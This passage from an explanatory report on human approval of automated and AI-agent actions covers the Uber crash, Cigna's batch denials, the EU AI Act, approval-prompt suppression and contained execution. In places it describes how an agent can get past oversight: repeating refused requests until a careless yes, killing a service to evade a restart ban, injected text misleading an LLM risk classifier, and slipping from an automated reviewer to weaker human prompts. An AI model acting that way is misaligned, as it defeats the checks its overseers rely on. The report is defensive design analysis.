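Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

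The NTSB gives Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's choice of where to cross and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages.

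Only Vasquez received criminal punishment. After reviewing the evidence, a county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that a crash was bound to happen eventually once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job", to keep her eyes on the road.

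### Missile crews and friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile-defence batteries shot down two friendly fighters, one British and one American, according to Fox News. Three crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* records that the British aircraft, a Tornado, was returning to base in Kuwait. The Patriot system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar.

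The battery's crew had little evidence against that classification. In a 2004 statement to Parliament, Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, listed the failure of the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly among several contributory factors. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed normal to the men flying the aircraft. The battery also could not count on other units to correct the mistake. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that links between the air-defence systems were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone".

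The board's full report is classified, and its public summary omits how long the crews had to decide. It is also unclear how much they could change. They followed a largely automatic procedure, and their training taught them to trust the software. The board considers that design necessary under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting the Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

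With so few real missiles, false alarms would have made up a large share of even a very accurate classifier's warnings. A classifier that mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would have been firing at its own side almost a third of the time. The batteries actually fired at all nine missiles and at least two friendly aircraft. None of the missiles did any damage to coalition forces, so the automation also did the job the Army had bought it for.

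The public accounts do not single out the crews for blame. Caplin said the battery had followed its rules for self-defence and that there was no single cause. The British report named the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the firing doctrine and the training as key factors. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system and giving operators more control. None of these was a disciplinary hearing, so they do not show how the Army treated the people who fired.

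### Claims signed in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna handled such reviews, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. A system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checked each test or treatment against a list of illnesses for which Cigna would cover it. If the patient's illness was not on the list, the claim went to one of the company's doctors for rejection.

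Former Cigna doctors said they saw no patient records and signed the rejections in batches. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time". Over two months in 2022, the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard showing how many claims they had cleared.

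Cigna had a financial reason not to want its doctors to open claim files, though the reporting does not show that it forbade them to. Former executives said that rejecting a claim after the ordinary review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It expected to reject about 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, saving about 2.4 million dollars. That is roughly 135 dollars per claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so rejecting these claims would save money only if nobody read them.

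The fast signatures do not prove that the rejections were wrong. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said it cheaply identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and some mismatches between a test and an illness may be obvious without a file. But Cigna was unlikely to learn of its mistakes, because it expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and overturned the decision.

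Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that nobody went without treatment, because the reviews took place after patients had received care. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. ProPublica mentions no penalty for the doctors or the company, and patients who did not appeal were left with the bill.

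### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can protect the machine and the organisation behind it, as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She calls this position a moral crumple zone. In her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times, she writes that the person in it "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". The "liability sponge" that Crootof and colleagues describe is much the same thing.

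The charge is most serious when a person had little control and still took most of the blame. None of the three cases clearly meets both conditions. Vasquez was the only person a court punished, but she had a working brake, a clear view and enough time. An operator who watched the road and still failed to see Herzberg would be a much better example. Vasquez's case does support the charge in another way, because Uber knew from its own checks that operators used their phones, and it could have reduced the danger far more easily than she could.

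The missile crews had less control than Vasquez, yet the public reports mostly blame the design, the rules and the training. So people with limited control over a system don't inevitably take the blame for its failures, at least when investigators examine the whole system.

At Cigna, a doctor's signature seems to have discouraged allegations of failure more than it directed blame to the doctor. Each letter carried a doctor's name, which suggested that a doctor had considered the case, and few patients were expected to argue. If the doctors had no practical chance to read the files, they signed decisions that they did not make.

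Elish's metaphor can mislead if it suggests that blaming one party leaves less blame for the others. Blaming either Vasquez or Uber does not excuse the other, so her conviction did not make Uber's decisions any more defensible. To decide who should answer for a failure, an organisation can ask what each party knew, what each could have changed, and how difficult or expensive those changes would have been.

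Amazon's sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes, which The Straits Times reports only second-hand, could create a crumple zone in future, depending largely on reviewers' workload. A senior engineer who reviews 30 changes a day at ten minutes each spends five hours on them. If agents double the number of changes, she either needs ten hours or has to review each one in half the time, and her name goes on all 60 in both cases.

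### What a single case can prove

A single case can prove that something is possible. The Tempe crash shows that a trained operator with a clear view and a working brake can still fail to prevent a death. If the internal documents are accurate, the Cigna case shows that a company can put a doctor's signature on a rejection without a doctor reading the file. A detailed record can also show how a failure happened, as the car's data do for the Tempe crash to within a fraction of a second.

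But a single failure cannot show how often people fail. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. The crash would look the same whether operators had prevented 200 other collisions on that route, and so caught more than 99% of them, or had been needed only once and failed to step in.

Hindsight also makes it easy to pick out the moment that mattered. Vasquez's 26.5-second look at her console was a longer lapse than the five seconds before the crash, but nobody was crossing the road during that longer look. It is hard to tell which change would have saved Herzberg. The NTSB reasonably treats the missing second operator as a lost safeguard, but in some experiments on pairs, a second watcher added little.

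### What the EU's AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Its rules on human oversight cover systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score people's credit. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a Patriot battery. A programmer's agent that deletes old files would not normally count as high-risk.

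Article 14 is mainly about design. A company that develops a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The company must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

The experiment with pilots and a false engine-fire warning suggests that awareness alone is weak protection. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that does not depend on operators noticing their own inattention. When an operator has looked away from the road for several seconds, the system alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor.

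Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate. The word "separately" should rule out primed checks like those on the hospital wards, but both people may still mistake a man who closely resembles the suspect for him.

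Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The three cases suggest that these requirements leave a lot open. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and had full authority to take over the car. Cigna's doctors had medical qualifications and the authority to sign, but at 1.2 seconds a claim they could not use their competence. Neither article sets a maximum workload, a minimum time for a decision or a catch rate. A regulator could still argue that an overseer with no time to read lacks the necessary support.

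These duties fall on the companies that develop and use the systems, not on the individual overseer. In principle this works against the moral crumple zone, because a company cannot meet its own duty by blaming an employee's mistake. The Act does not stop prosecutors from charging that employee under other laws, as Arizona prosecutors did with Vasquez.

The EU has postponed the two articles, so nobody knows yet how strictly regulators will apply them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

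### When a human step is only nominal

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies a reason to add a person to an automated decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but a company that relies on it must still let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

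A company cannot claim that a decision was not "solely" automated just because an employee clicked "approve" at the end, according to guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related argument in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman refused a loan had asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

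The judges were concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank might not be able to. Under the ruling, Article 22 still applies to a score that largely settles the outcome, even if a bank employee handles the last step.

The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A high rate of agreement is not conclusive, for the same reason that a high approval rate is not. If a loan officer nearly always follows the score, a court would need to know what else she looked at, how long she spent, and whether she departed from the score when it was wrong. A court could easily find that the influence was strong enough if she had no other information and signed 50 refusals in ten seconds.

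### Whether requiring a human makes people safer

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind require oversight that people are generally unable to provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people follow bad advice, override good advice and add biases of their own. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because a government agency can defend a flawed or unjust tool by pointing to the official who has the final say. The official then takes the blame for problems that began with the tool or with the decision to buy it.

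Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review both before the agency went ahead. This is demanding, but it would exclude the weakest gates, because an agency could not count a signature as a safeguard unless it had tested whether the people signing caught errors.

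One reply is that there are reasons to require a human besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a job needs a person who can hear an objection, consider facts the system never had, and change the result. Without such a person, the decision may be impossible to contest, however accurate the system is on average.

Van Terheyden's case supports the reply only in part. He got his money because an outside reviewer read his records, after two Cigna doctors had dealt with his claim without helping him. A right to contest a decision therefore justifies an independent reviewer with time to read the file, but it is a much weaker reason to have someone sign every routine decision in advance. If only one patient in twenty appeals, an appeals process also leaves most mistakes in place.

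The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether overseers prevent discrimination, one of the harms that the AI Act is meant to reduce. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), by Gaudeul and colleagues, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

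The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair system, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also suggested a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

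Discrimination may not be visible in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Each recommendation might look reasonable by itself, and an overseer who sees ten applicants a day would have little chance of noticing the pattern. Someone who compares the monthly totals could see it at once. To catch this kind of harm, an organisation needs to check the system's results in bulk, whatever it asks of the people who approve each decision.

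The experiment supports Green's first objection, at least for discrimination. It did not test the reply about contesting decisions, because the rejected applicants had no way to appeal.

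## Ways of suppressing repeated requests

An approver who has answered the same question five times will probably give it little thought the sixth time. Suppression keeps a repeated request from reaching a person again. A gate can merge duplicates, reuse an earlier approval, reuse an earlier denial, or hold requests for later or batched delivery. Each method saves attention but can also hide a request that someone needed to see.

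### Six requests to restart one service

Suppose an agent looks after an online shop and asks six times in one afternoon to restart `checkout`, the service that takes orders. A restart normally interrupts orders for a few seconds. The approver answers the first prompt at 14:05. For simplicity, assume the agent asks at the same six times whatever she answers.

| Time | Situation |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Checkout is slow |
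| 14:01 | The agent has had no reply and asks again |
| 14:02 | The agent has still had no reply and asks again |
| 14:20 | Checkout is slow |
| 14:40 | Checkout is slow |
| 15:10 | Checkout has stopped taking orders, and an engineer is halfway through copying the order records to a new database |

If the gate merges duplicates, the approver sees one prompt for the three requests that arrive before 14:05, and if she approves, the service restarts once instead of three times. Requests that arrive after her answer produce new prompts, so she answers four prompts in all. Merging is the safest way to suppress requests because an old answer never decides a new request.

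If the gate also stores approvals, she answers only one prompt. This does no harm at 14:20 and 14:40, but at 15:10 the restart interrupts the copying and may leave the new database incomplete.

Now suppose she says no at 14:05, because a sale runs until 15:00 and a restart would empty customers' baskets. A gate that stores her answer will automatically refuse every later request. By 15:10 the sale is over and the shop can't take orders, but she never learns that the agent is still requesting a restart.

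Finally, the gate could deliver requests in a batch every half hour. She would answer three prompts, at 14:30, 15:00 and 15:30. No request would run on an old answer, but the shop would be unable to take orders for at least 20 minutes before she found out. Delay works better for problems that often clear up by themselves, because the gate can drop the request if the problem is gone before the next batch.

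At 15:10 someone has to weigh lost sales against an interrupted copy. The agent's command is the same as before, so the gate will send this decision to the approver promptly only if it detects that the situation has changed.

### What counts as the same request

A gate recognises a repeat by comparing a new request with an old one. It can compare the action, the target, the parameters (the options that change how the action runs), the requester and the state of the system.

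| Detail compared | Example of too loose a match | Example of too tight a match |
|---|---|---|
| Action | A yes to restarting also covers shutting down | A restart through a different tool counts as new |
| Target | A yes for the test copy also covers the live shop | Each of 20 identical servers needs its own yes |
| Parameters | A yes to a restart that waits for open orders also covers one that drops them | A slightly longer waiting time counts as new |
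| Requester | A yes to the monitoring agent also covers an agent that has just read a stranger's web page | Each new session of the same agent counts as new |
| State | A yes given before the copying began also covers a restart during it | Any change in memory use counts as new |

A gate that matches requests too loosely lets a new action through on an old approval, while one that matches too strictly fails to suppress repeats. For instance, if the gate compared the agent's explanations word for word, it might count all six requests as new, because a language model often phrases the same reason differently.

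A designer can decide what to compare by asking which changes could have altered the approver's answer. Slightly higher memory use would not have changed her mind about the restart, but the copying might have. State is the hardest detail to get right, because nobody can list in advance every event that might matter.

Comparing commands by their effects instead of their text avoids some of these mistakes. A gate that stored an approval for the text of Grigorev's `terraform destroy` would have let the command run both before and after his agent replaced the state file. A gate that compared lists of what the command would delete would have requested approval again once the live course platform appeared on the list.

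Anthropic has built some of these comparisons into auto mode, its automated reviewer. The reviewer checks whether a destination is public, private or trusted before code leaves the user's machine, because the destination can determine whether an upload is routine or a leak. It also checks what unsaved changes a command could discard before the command runs. Many users have written standing rules broad enough to let any code run, and auto mode suspends these rules until the user switches to another mode.

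Too loose a match can also create needless prompts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital and found that prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Some alerts were false because the software looked for interacting drugs over too long a period or ignored facts about the patient, such as a measurement of heart rhythm. Suppressing repeats of a false alert would save some clicks, but a better rule would prevent the first one too.

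A remembered refusal can usually be matched to new requests more loosely than a remembered approval. An overly broad approval may let a harmful action run, whereas an overly broad refusal usually only delays the work. A refusal that is too narrow may also fail to prevent the harm. For example, an agent that may not restart `checkout` could end the program and let the system start it again automatically. *Let the Agent Do It?* therefore recommends that tools let users distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an approach. A user could forbid an agent to read a password file, or forbid anything that requires the password.

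### Expiry, reopening and a visible count

A remembered answer should expire when the reasons for it no longer hold. In the restart example, the approver could allow "up to two more restarts before 15:00" or refuse "until the sale ends at 15:00". Either answer covers the requests at 14:20 and 14:40, and the system prompts her again at 15:10. She then answers two prompts instead of six, including the one that needs thought.

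A time limit alone is not enough to restrict a reusable approval. An agent stuck in a loop could restart a service every minute, so an approval that lasts an hour would allow 60 restarts. A limit on the number of uses would stop the agent much sooner.

Disuse is another reason to let permission lapse. A user may have had a good reason to let an app use the camera last year, but the app doesn't need it now if nobody opens it. Android resets an app's permissions if nobody uses the app for a few months, and Android Developers Blog (2021) announced that this feature would be extended to billions more devices.

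An approval should sometimes be reconsidered because of how the requester behaves after receiving it. In December 2022, Google's Chrome team identified websites that sent many notifications their users ignored. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chrome withdrew the permissions users had given to the worst of these sites, because the original prompt had not adequately warned those users.

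Suppression also removes the evidence that would show whether it is still justified. Chrome keeps a list of sites whose requests most users block, and shows a less noticeable prompt on them. If everyone saw only that prompt, Google could not tell whether a site had improved. *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) explains that 30% of users therefore still see the ordinary prompt on these sites. If enough of them stop blocking a site's requests, Chrome takes the site off the list.

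A company could test its standing rules in a similar way by sending a random sample of the requests they cover to a person. Suppose a rule allows 1,000 restarts a month, and 2% of them should now be refused. A sample of 50 would contain one of these on average, but about a third of samples would contain none. A sample with none in one month is therefore weak evidence that the rule is still sound.

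The gate should also show how many requests it has suppressed. A service that needs six restarts in 70 minutes probably has a fault that restarting won't fix. If the 15:10 prompt reads "sixth request since 14:00, three restarts so far", the approver has a reason to look for another solution. Without the count, she knows less than if she had answered every prompt. She also needs a record she can open that lists each request and the rule used to answer it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or logs of this kind.

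### Asking again after a refusal

A gate that shows a refused request to the same approver again gives the agent another chance to get a careless yes. Suppose an approver wrongly allows a harmful request one time in five. If she sees it six times and her answers are independent, there is a 74% chance that she allows it at least once. For login approvals, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends number matching, in which users must type a number from the login screen into a phone app, so that someone worn down by repeated requests can't let an attacker in with a single tap.

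Android 11 and later versions stop showing an app's request for a particular permission after the user has tapped "Deny" for it more than once, according to Android Developers. CommonsWare's *Multiple Rejections = Denial* adds that the two refusals need not be consecutive, and that closing the box with the "Back" button doesn't count as a refusal. Users who change their minds can grant the permission in the phone's settings.

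Software can wrongly treat a dismissed prompt as a refusal. Unity's bug report *Wrong callback after swipe away the permission dialog* describes a case in which its game-making tool treated swiping away a permission prompt as a final refusal, although Android does not treat it as final. Someone who closes an approval request to finish a sentence may not have decided anything, so the approval gate should let the agent ask again.

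Android's approach suits a phone, where the approver usually owns the device and will notice if an app stops working. In a company, silently and permanently refusing a request can leave a service broken without anyone knowing that the agent is still sending it. A request repeated after a refusal should therefore go to the owner, along with the approver's reason for refusing. The agent may be stuck, the refusal may have been a mistake, or conditions may have changed. The approver's prompt offers only yes or no, but the owner can correct the agent's instructions, have someone repair the service or overrule the refusal.

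The owner may be asleep, so the refusal should stand until someone answers, and urgent requests need a deputy. If the approver is also the owner, the gate could replace the repeated request with a message that the agent has tried four times to do something she refused, along with options to stop the agent or change its instructions.

Claude Code uses its limit on repeated blocks differently. It returns to manual approvals if the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. One advantage of this limit is that isolated false blocks would rarely reach it. At the 0.4% false-block rate in Anthropic's March tests, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. Three blocks in a row are much more likely to mean that the agent keeps trying something the reviewer won't allow, rightly or wrongly.

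The decision then passes to ordinary prompts, which is a weakness because people caught far fewer dangerous commands this way than the reviewer did in Anthropic's August trial. An agent that persists with a harmful plan could therefore move from the stronger check to the weaker one. People may be more careful when they know the reviewer has just blocked three actions, but the trial didn't test this. Listing the blocked actions and the reasons in the prompt would at least give people something to judge.

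### Sorting drug alerts by severity

Another way to spare people's attention is to interrupt them only for serious matters. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same drug-interaction checking service. Only one displayed alerts differently according to severity. Over a year, the two centres produced 71,350 alerts. Prescribers accepted 29% of alerts at the centre that tiered them and 10% at the other.

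Prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital with tiers and 34% at the hospital without them. The tiered software blocked every prescriber from ordering the two drugs together, in effect applying a stored refusal, so the 100% doesn't show that anyone paid more attention. The moderately severe alerts are better evidence about attention, since prescribers could override them at both hospitals. They accepted 29% with tiers and 10% without, though other differences between the hospitals may explain part of that gap.

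Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston made the opposite change in 2015, when it replaced its own software for outpatient prescriptions with a commercial system. The old software blocked the most dangerous drug combinations, required a reason before allowing moderately dangerous ones, and showed mild warnings as text that did not interrupt the doctor. In the new system, every alert interrupted the doctor. The alerts appeared together when the doctor signed the orders, and one click could dismiss them all.

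*Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Wright, Aaron and colleagues, 2018) found that interrupting alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders after a switch to a new system. Acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4% for the most severe alerts, and from 29.3% to 7.5% for those of medium severity. The new system had a longer list of interactions, including more unimportant ones, but this can't explain the whole fall, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For example, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9% for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin.

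Overall, doctors acted on about 0.6 alerts per 100 orders before the change and 0.7 after it. Before the change, they were answering more than five times as many alerts for almost the same number of changed prescriptions.

In March 2016 the hospital stopped showing the mildest alerts unless a doctor asked for them, which halved the number of interruptions about drug interactions. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. The number of alerts seems to matter, but not enough to explain most of the earlier fall. Wright and colleagues think the loss of clear tiers mattered most. They rely partly on a study by Paterno and colleagues, which they describe as showing a change over time at one hospital, although it compared two hospitals. The late timing of the alerts and the single click to dismiss them could also be responsible.

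Neither study measured harm to patients or checked whether prescribers accepted the right alerts. Blocking a combination guarantees that nobody orders it through the system, which improves safety if no patient should ever take the two drugs together. For the other alerts, the studies show only that prescribers acted on more of them.

### Quieter prompts in Chrome

Websites can ask permission to send notifications, but in March 2020, Chrome users granted only 10% of these requests on desktop computers and 21% on Android phones. Google designed a quieter prompt, a small icon or bar which shows that notifications are blocked and lets the user allow them.

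When Google showed quiet designs to random groups of people testing an early version of Chrome, the share of requests they granted fell by 79% to 98%, depending on the design. People were evidently missing many requests they would have granted. Chrome therefore used the quiet prompt only on sites whose requests most users blocked, and for users who had blocked three requests in a row within 28 days.

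Bilogrevic and colleagues tested these rules for ten days with more than 40 million users, half of whom saw only ordinary prompts. The table gives the average rates per user.

| Response to requests | Ordinary prompts only | Quiet prompts where the rules applied |
|---|---|---|
| Granted, desktop | 10.0% | 9.8% |
| Blocked, desktop | 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Granted, Android | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Blocked, Android | 56.1% | 38.5% |
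| Ignored, Android | 4% | 20% |

Android users blocked fewer requests and granted almost as many as before. This is strong evidence that the rules reduced interruptions with little downside for people who wanted notifications. The trial did not measure whether people allowed fewer deceptive or harmful sites, so it does not show whether the rules improved safety.

Google later replaced the rule about three refusals with a model that predicts whether a user will grant a request. Harbach and colleagues report a precision of over 99%. If this means that users granted fewer than 1% of the quieted requests, the figure overstates how well the model predicts what people want, because they seldom grant a request they haven't noticed. Suppose people would grant 10% of requests in an ordinary prompt, and a quiet prompt cuts that by 79%. They would grant only 2.1% of quieted requests, so even quieting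 requests at random would give a precision of about 98%.

In a survey of 13,100 desktop users, 51% said they had not noticed the quiet prompt, and 84% rated quieting as at least moderately helpful. Harbach and colleagues count the 51% as a success, which is reasonable when the worst result is a missed notification. If the 15:10 restart request used the same design, about half of approvers would not know that the shop had stopped taking orders.

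### Alarms in control rooms and computer systems

Industrial plants had to deal with repeated signals long before AI agents existed. In July 1994 a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The operators struggled for hours to bring the plant under control, without realising that a valve shown as open on their screens was shut. Hundreds of alarms sounded in the last minutes before escaping fuel exploded. Even if the alarms were accurate, nobody could have read and acted on so many.

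EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of engineering firms, and the American standard ISA-18.2 set out how to prevent alarm floods. Both treat roughly one alarm every ten minutes as a manageable average for an operator. They also describe ways to group related alarms and to "shelve" a nuisance alarm, or mute it for a limited time while keeping it on a visible list. A rate target measures the operator's load, not whether the operator notices real faults, and a plant could meet it by removing useful alarms. Similarly, if agents make 60 requests an hour and a company lets only six reach a person, the company still has to decide whether to allow, refuse or hold the other 54.

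Software teams use similar methods when their systems fail. Prometheus' *Alertmanager* describes a widely used program that removes duplicate alerts and groups similar ones into a single notification. This helps most in a large failure, when hundreds or thousands of alerts may fire at once. A team can also set up inhibition, which mutes alerts that follow from another one. If a server is down, for example, engineers don't need a separate alert for every service on it. A silence mutes alerts for a set time if they match a chosen pattern.

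Grafana, which makes monitoring software, warns that careless inhibition rules can silently suppress alerts and make problems harder to detect. If an alert about a failed server suppresses alerts about the services on it, one of those services might have a separate fault that nobody will see until the server is running again.

Grouping approval requests needs more care than grouping monitoring alerts, because a single yes authorises every action in the group. If 19 of 20 restarts are harmless and the other would interrupt the copying of order records, the approver must be able to see the list and refuse only that one. The design should avoid what happened in Boston, where a single click dismissed a whole batch of drug alerts.

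### When fewer prompts are worth the risk

Automatically approving repeats of an approved request makes the approval step safer only if the extra attention the approver can give the remaining requests lets her catch more harmful ones in total than before. Her new catch rate, multiplied by the number of harmful requests that still reach her, must exceed her old catch rate multiplied by the total number of harmful requests.

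Suppose a reviewer used to catch four out of ten harmful requests. If a standing rule now allows one of the ten without asking her, she must catch more than four of the other nine (44%) for approval to stop more harmful requests than before. If the rule allows three, she must catch more than four of the remaining seven (57%).

At the Boston hospital, halving the interruptions raised acceptance of the most severe alerts by about 40%, from 9.1% to 12.7%. If the approver's catch rate rose in the same proportion, from 40% to 56%, the rule that let one harmful request through would make the gate safer, because she would catch about five of the remaining nine instead of four of the original ten. The rule that let three through would make the gate slightly less safe, because she would catch about 3.9 of the remaining seven. This is only an illustration, because accepting an alert is not the same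 as catching harm, and the hospital removed mild alerts instead of repeated ones.

A company can test a suppression rule at its own approval gate by planting requests that resemble an approved one but differ in a detail that matters, such as the target or the state of the system, and counting how many the rule allows. It can also plant requests that the approver should reject, and check whether the approver catches a larger share of them than before the rule was introduced.

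## Designing an approval path

An approval gate's effectiveness depends in large part on what happens before the approver sees a prompt. Suppose an online shop tells an agent to remove test accounts, and the agent asks to delete 412 accounts from the live customer database. Nine of them belong to real customers who placed an order this month. Whether anyone notices them depends on how the shop sorts the request, who receives it and what the prompt shows.

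### Sorting by harm and reversibility

The shop first needs to know how much harm a request could do and whether anyone could undo it. Anthropic graded flagged sessions on a single scale that combined the two, from 0 for a fully reversible action, such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Approvals should keep the two questions separate, because a large change that anyone can reverse may need no approval, while a small payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. The shop could restore the 412 accounts from last night's backup but would lose today's orders, so it should treat the deletion as irreversible.

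The Amazon Web Services guideline *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends that fixed rules, rather than a language model, make the final classification of a request's risk. A language model may have read the same untrusted text as the agent, and instructions hidden in that text could cause it to mark a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules can also use warning signs such as an unusual hour or a sudden burst of requests.

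A company should write these rules down, because reviewers can differ about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer and label the same 125 agent actions in each role. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were simulated, the results are weak evidence of how much engineers would disagree.

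The case for sorting approval requests rests mostly on judgement. The closest field evidence is that prescribers accepted more drug alerts at a hospital that ranked the alerts by severity than at one that did not.

### Forbidding some requests and containing others

Some requests should never reach an approver. Anthropic's automated reviewer is designed never to approve "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said the same about root access, which gives full control of a machine. A fixed rule would still enforce these limits after 50 prompts, when a practitioner's attention might have lapsed. This recommendation rests on an analogy with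 prescribing software that blocked the most dangerous drug combinations outright. Such a block is suitable only where legitimate exceptions are very rare.

Reversible actions can often run without human approval if the system contains them. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes Caper, a system that does this for shell commands. The agent works in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and no network connection. Caper saves a snapshot of the container, runs the command, and gives a language model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it attempted. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

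Running the command first will show what it does. For example, `make clean && make` usually deletes old build files and rebuilds a program. But each project defines what `clean` deletes, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code and its history.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Each task also had a safe version, with the same command but a harmless tool. Caper blocked only 1% of these, so indiscriminate blocking can't explain its lower harm rate. On a second set of 682 tasks with more varied harms, Caper's harm rate was 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the next best system.

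These are good results, but they come from benchmarks. Wu and colleagues built the first set of tasks themselves, and all the harms in that set were changes to files, which Caper records directly. Each system attempted each task once, and no human approvers took part.

Containment also has a limit, because restoring a snapshot can't recall an email or a payment. Caper therefore cuts off the network. Inside such a container, Grigorev's `terraform destroy` couldn't have reached the cloud servers. It would have deleted nothing, but the report couldn't have shown what the command would have deleted with network access. For actions on outside services, the approver needs a preview from the service itself. Terraform can print a list of what it would destroy, and the shop could run its deletion on a copy of the database and see which accounts disappear.

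AWS suggests a stricter approach, in which one reviewer approves even low-risk changes and only read-only actions run without approval. This seems a poor use of the reviewer's attention when the company can contain and undo a change. The reviewer would spend most of the day on requests where a mistake would do little harm, and would be less alert for the others.

### How many requests a person should see

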